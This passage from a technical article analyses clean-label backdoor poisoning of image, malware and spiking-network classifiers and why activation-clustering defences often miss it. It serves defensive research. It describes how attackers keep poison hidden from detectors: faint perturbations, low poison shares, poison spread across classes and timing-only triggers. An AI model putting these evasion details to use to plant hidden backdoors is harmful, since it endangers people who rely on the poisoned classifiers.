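Other poisoned images don't contain the trigger. The attacker makes faint changes across each image so that training on the altered images teaches the network to respond to a trigger that appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent*, by Souri, Fowl and colleagues, presents an attack of this kind. In its main experiments, no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the paper describes the altered images as hardly distinguishable from the originals by eye.

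Chen and colleagues expected such attacks to be difficult, because the attacker doesn't know what network the defender will train. The results on CIFAR-10 partly support this. The attack success rate was 85.3 percent when the attacker prepared the images using the defender's network design. It averaged about 30 percent when the attacker used a single network of a different design, but rose to 53.6 percent when the attacker used several networks, all with designs different from the defender's.

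### What is left for two-means to find

Chen and colleagues' 2018 argument for separation relies on poisoned examples keeping features of their source class. They define the attack as inserting source-class examples labelled as the target class, so their definition excludes correctly labelled poison. A correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a yellow square has the features of a speed-limit sign, like the clean examples in its class, so only the trigger's effect on the activations can set it apart.

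In the toy network with three neurons, a clean speed-limit sign produces the activations (0, 1, 0), and the same sign with a yellow square produces (0, 1, 1). The distance between them is 1, compared with √3 between a clean speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign. By the rough condition for two-means, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ must exceed a fixed amount, where $\varepsilon$ is the within-class poison share and $D$ is the distance. Since $D^2$ falls from 3 to 1, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ must triple. If two-means could only just isolate mislabelled poison at a share of 5 percent, it would need a share of about 17 percent to isolate correctly labelled poison.

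The trace could be stronger than this in a real network. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* found that, on CIFAR-10, adding the trigger to target-class images moved their average activations by slightly more than the distance between triggered images from other classes and clean target-class images. A network that has learned its trigger well may therefore separate correctly labelled poison from clean images about as clearly as it separates mislabelled poison.

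Activation clustering doesn't help much when the poison contains only faint changes. Since the trigger isn't in the training images, it can't affect their activations. Detection therefore depends on whether the faint changes themselves move the activations far enough.

If two-means can't isolate the poisoned examples, the relative cluster size and the silhouette score reflect only the natural variation in the class. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues recommend clustering mainly against dirty-label attacks. For clean-label attacks, they suggest other approaches, such as training methods that limit the influence of poisoned data.

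*Jigsaw Puzzle* describes a clean-label attack on malware classifiers in which the trigger hides only one family of malware, such as the attacker's own. In one test with working software, the classifier passed 92.5 percent of triggered programs from the chosen family as harmless, but only 13.3 percent of those from other families. *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that activation clustering was easier to evade than the strongest defence tested.

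### Retraining clears the poison

Exclusionary reclassification fails even if two-means isolates the poison perfectly. Suppose the suspect cluster contains 500 real speed-limit signs with yellow squares. The defender removes them and trains a new network on the remaining data, which contains no yellow squares. The new network can still recognize speed-limit signs by their numbers, so it might classify 480 of the removed signs as speed limits, 12 as stop signs and 8 as other signs. The ExRe score is 480/12, or 40, which is high enough for the cluster to pass as clean, so the defender returns all the poison to the training data.

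Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a clean cluster would get a similar score. If the new network learns the backdoor from poisoned examples left in the training data, the score may be even higher, since the square and the number both indicate the same label.

Attacks that make the poisoned images hard to classify, so that the network relies more on the trigger, may be an exception. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* uses this approach. A new network without the backdoor might misclassify many of these images, which would lower the ExRe score. But a low score would indicate that the images are hard to recognise, and clean images can be too.

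Looking at the cluster is more useful when the trigger is visible. A mosaic of the 500 speed-limit signs would show a yellow square on each one, which should make the defender suspicious even though every label is correct. If the changes were faint, the mosaic would look like any other set of speed-limit signs.

Relabelling the poisoned images can't repair the network either. They already have the correct label, so further training on them would strengthen the link between the yellow square and speed limits, and the defender has to delete them instead.

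### Tests with digits and clothes

Guo and colleagues tested activation clustering on clean-label attacks with visible triggers. On MNIST, they added a 3-by-3-pixel pattern to images of the target class. On greyscale images of clothes, they used a much stronger trigger, a ramp that adds brightness from left to right, rising to the full brightness range at the right edge. At each poisoning rate, they tried all ten classes as the target and kept only the attacks that worked.

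| Within-class poison share | Successful MNIST attacks | Mean AUC, MNIST | Poison caught, MNIST | Mean AUC, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 3 of 10 | 0.533 | 0% | 0.618 |
| 9.6% | 3 of 10 | 0.528 | 0% | 0.513 |
| 13.4% | 3 of 10 | 0.610 | 0% | 0.940 |
| 18.6% | 5 of 10 | 0.746 | 38.4% | 1.000 |
| 25.8% | 5 of 10 | 0.959 | 92.9% | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 5 of 10 | 0.975 | 31.5% | 1.000 |
| 45.0% | 5 of 10 | 0.969 | 0% | 1.000 |

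On MNIST, two-means hardly separated the poison from the clean images at the two lowest poison shares. An AUC of 0.533 means that the smaller cluster contained a percentage of the poison only about 7 points higher than the percentage of the clean images it contained. The split became good at a poison share of 25.8 percent and stayed good above that, but the size cutoff then missed most or all of the poison because the cluster was too large. The method caught most of the poison at only one of the seven shares in the table.

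Correct labels made the poison harder to find. Activation clustering caught 38.4 percent of the correctly labelled poison at a share of 18.6 percent, about the same proportion as it caught of the mislabelled poison at a share of 9.6 percent. By the rough condition, the required distance is 2.1 standard deviations at the 18.6 percent share and 2.7 at the 9.6 percent share. This suggests that the correctly labelled poison lay about three quarters as far from the clean images as the mislabelled poison did. The toy network shows a larger difference in the same direction.

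On the clothing images, the split was already good at 13.4 percent and perfect at 18.6 percent and above. The stronger trigger is a likely reason, though the images and the network also differed. So an attacker who strengthens the trigger to plant the backdoor more reliably may also make the poison easier to isolate.

Few attacks succeeded, which is good for the defender but makes the averages less reliable. For every MNIST share in the table, at least half of the attempts failed to meet Guo and colleagues' criteria for success. At the three lowest shares, each average comes from only three networks.

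### Why the overall averages point the other way

Guo and colleagues also report an average AUC over all poison shares. For activation clustering on MNIST, it is 0.785 against the clean-label attack and 0.728 against the dirty-label attack with the same trigger. From these averages alone, clean-label poison would seem easier to detect.

The dirty-label and clean-label averages cover different poison shares. The dirty-label results include shares of 2.5 and 5 percent, where two-means performs poorly, and 55 percent, where poisoned examples are the majority and an AUC of 0.001 pulls the average down. The published clean-label results range only from 6.9 to 45 percent.

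The average AUC is 0.76 for the clean-label attack and 0.94 for the dirty-label attack across the five shares, between 9.6 and 35.9 percent, that appear in both sets of results. Guo and colleagues conclude that activation clustering does better against dirty-label poison.

### Filtering out Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues tested activation clustering against poisoned images that were only faintly altered. They altered 500 images from the target class, which amounted to 10 percent of that class and 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. They then added the trigger, a small, colourful patch, to test images from one source class.

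The appendix of the preprint *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes the procedure for the two filters. The researchers trained a network on the poisoned data, removed the images that the filter flagged, and trained a second network from scratch on the rest. They then measured the second network's attack success rate and its accuracy on clean images.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
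| None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Differentially private training | 13.1% | 70.0% |

Activation clustering removed most of the backdoor's effect, but it also lowered accuracy by more than most developers would accept. The network made about 2,760 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, up from 780.

*ASSET* evaluates detectors both by the shares of poisoned and clean examples they flag and by how a network trained on the remaining data behaves. Souri and colleagues report only the second kind of result, so the number of poisoned images that activation clustering caught is unknown.

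Their other experiments suggest roughly how many poisoned images each defense removed. The attack success rate was 24.7 percent with only 50 poisoned images and 49.8 percent with 100. If activation clustering brought the rate down to 15.2 percent just by removing poison, it must have left fewer than 50 of the 500 poisoned images, and so caught more than 90 percent. By the same reasoning, spectral signatures left between 50 and 100.

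But a filter can also weaken a backdoor by damaging the network's training. Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to the updates without identifying or removing any poison, had almost the same attack success rate and accuracy as activation clustering. The large loss of accuracy after activation clustering suggests that the filter deleted many clean images. If it deleted much of the target class, the new network may have become less likely to predict that class.

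The result is therefore good evidence that filtering suppressed the backdoor, but only weak evidence that activation clustering found the poison. A useful comparison would be to delete the same number of images from each class at random, as in the *SCR* experiments. If the backdoor survived random deletion, the filter's choice of images must have mattered.

The evidence that the defense detected poisoned images is stronger for spectral signatures. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, so damage to the network's training is a less likely explanation for the drop in attack success. Still, if Souri and colleagues applied the original rule to every class with a bound of 500, spectral signatures deleted 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean.

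They also tried spreading the faint changes over images from all ten classes, each with its correct label. The attack success rate fell to 41.9 percent, but the poison also fell from 10 percent of the target class to an average of 1 percent of each class. By the rough condition, two-means would need a distance of about 8 standard deviations, instead of 2.7, to isolate the poison. They didn't test the filters on this version.

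### Poison in the timing of events

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking neural networks, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses. The networks classified recordings made up of events, each marking a brightness change at one pixel at a particular time. The attack changes only the timing of the events. Each pixel keeps the same number of events, so an image made by adding up all the events in a recording looks exactly the same.

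The researchers tried three ways of changing the timing: squeezing all the events into a short burst, moving them towards the start, or shifting the whole recording in time. They tested each on three datasets and two network designs, and trained three networks for each of the 18 combinations. The poison made up 10 percent of the target class in two datasets and about half in the third, DVS-Gesture, which had only 97 recordings in that class.

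The activation clustering method averaged each neuron's pulses over the 16 time steps of a recording and used ICA to reduce the averages to ten dimensions. It then split the target class with two-means and treated the smaller cluster as suspect if the silhouette score was above 0.10. The test measured the share of poisoned recordings the method caught when it could flag at most 1 percent of the clean ones, a limit at which random guessing would catch 1 percent of the poison.

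Activation clustering caught none of the poison with the burst trigger, on any dataset or network. It did better than chance in only three of the 18 combinations, all with events moved towards the start. Riaño and colleagues count only one of these as a positive detection, because results for the other two varied too much between training runs, and they call the method uninformative.

One of the two discounted results deserves more credit. Its average detection rate was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.33. Those figures would result if the method caught all the poison in two runs and none in the third, which is plausible for a rule that flags either a whole cluster or nothing. The method is still too unreliable for a defender to depend on.

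The six results for shifted recordings provide little evidence about the detector, because the attack rarely worked. Its success rate was at most 22 percent, and at most 5 percent in five of the six cases.

With the burst trigger, spectral signatures caught all the poison on two datasets in one of the network designs, using the same averaged activations in which activation clustering had caught none. The poison was therefore detectable in those activations, but the clustering procedure missed it.

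The strict limit on false positives may be part of the reason. One of these two datasets was N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded as events, where the researchers searched 592 poisoned and 3,000 clean recordings. A smaller cluster containing all the poisoned recordings and 31 clean ones would exceed the limit, and the defender couldn't adjust a threshold to keep only the most suspicious recordings. The published score doesn't distinguish such a nearly perfect split from a useless one.

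The other dataset was DVS-Gesture, where the target class contained 48 poisoned and 49 clean recordings. Even if clustering separated them perfectly, the two clusters would differ in size by only one recording. The rough calculation for ten rescaled dimensions gives a silhouette score just under 0.10, which is too low to flag the class.

The attack also didn't always need much poison. On N-MNIST, the burst trigger worked every time with only 59 altered recordings, 1 percent of the target class. A defender therefore can't assume that a clean-label attacker must poison enough of a class for two-means clustering to detect.

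A much simpler detector counted the events in each time step and compared the pattern with that of 2,000 clean recordings. It caught all the poison in every dataset and network, both with the burst trigger and with the events moved towards the start. Riaño and colleagues caution that they designed it for these changes in timing, and that an attacker who knew about it might find others.

### Density-based clustering and a test of each centre

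Clean-label poison isn't undetectable in principle. *ASSET* points to a standard result in statistics, that the smallest possible error in telling two distributions apart is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how little the distributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If poisoned images never occur naturally among clean ones, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. The result doesn't tell the defender how to build one.

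Guo and colleagues also cluster activations, but they replace two-means and the tests that follow it. For each class, they reduce the activations to two dimensions with UMAP and cluster them with DBSCAN. With their settings, DBSCAN builds clusters around examples that have at least 20 examples, including themselves, within a distance of 0.8. They flag any examples left outside every cluster as poison.

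DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance and can find a small dense group beside a large one, which avoids the main weakness of two-means when poison is scarce. But it may split a clean class into several natural subgroups, so the defender still needs a way to recognise poison.

For this, the defender uses examples known to be clean. Let $r$ be the average activation vector of a suspect cluster and $m$ the average for trusted examples of the same class. Their difference is

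$$\beta = r - m$$

The defender adds $\beta$ to the activations of trusted examples from the other classes, replaces any negative values with zero, and classifies the results with the network's output layer. If enough of the examples now fall in the suspect cluster's class, the method flags the cluster as poison. The required share was about 2 percent in the CIFAR-10 tests and 5 percent in a test on face recognition.

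In the toy network, the poisoned speed-limit signs average (0, 1, 1) and the trusted ones average (0, 1, 0), so $\beta$ is (0, 0, 1), which is the trace of the yellow square. Adding it to an ordinary stop sign, (1, 0, 0), gives (1, 0, 1). The network scores this 2 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", so the label changes. A clean subgroup of speed-limit signs might instead average (0, 1.2, 0). Adding its $\beta$, (0, 0.2, 0), to the stop sign gives scores of 2 and 0.4, so the label stays the same.

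This test checks whether the feature that sets a cluster apart can change how the model labels other images, as a backdoor trigger does. Unlike exclusionary reclassification, it doesn't check whether the poison is mislabeled.

Guo and colleagues chose this threshold the same way as the size cutoff for activation clustering. In the clean-label MNIST attacks, their method caught 96.6 percent of the poison on average and flagged 5 percent of the clean images in the target class. Its AUC was 0.972 at a poison share of 6.9 percent, at which activation clustering performed close to chance. On the clothing images, it caught all the poison and flagged 5.3 percent of the clean images.

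Most of the flagged images can be clean even when the method catches most of the poisoned ones. If 6.9 percent of the MNIST target class is poisoned, the class contains about 445 poisoned images, and the method catches about 420 of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the clean images across all ten classes, that adds about 3,000 clean images.

The new clustering algorithm may not explain all of the improvement over activation clustering. SCAn and Beatrix, which also use trusted examples, did slightly better than Guo and colleagues' method on the clean-label MNIST attacks, with average AUCs of 0.984 and 0.990 against 0.981. Beatrix failed on the clothing images, however, with an average AUC of 0.519, while Guo and colleagues' method reached 0.997. Guo and colleagues didn't test their method against clean-label poison that contains only faint changes. Such poison might not form a separate cluster,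 or its $\beta$ might not contain the trigger's trace.

The method also needs trusted data, which the original activation clustering did not. Guo and colleagues used 100 clean images per class, which is 1,000 images for MNIST and would be 4,300 for a dataset with 43 classes. Checking the labels won't reveal clean-label poison, because its labels are correct, and inspecting the images may not reveal it either when the changes are faint. The defender therefore needs images from a source that the attacker could not have altered.
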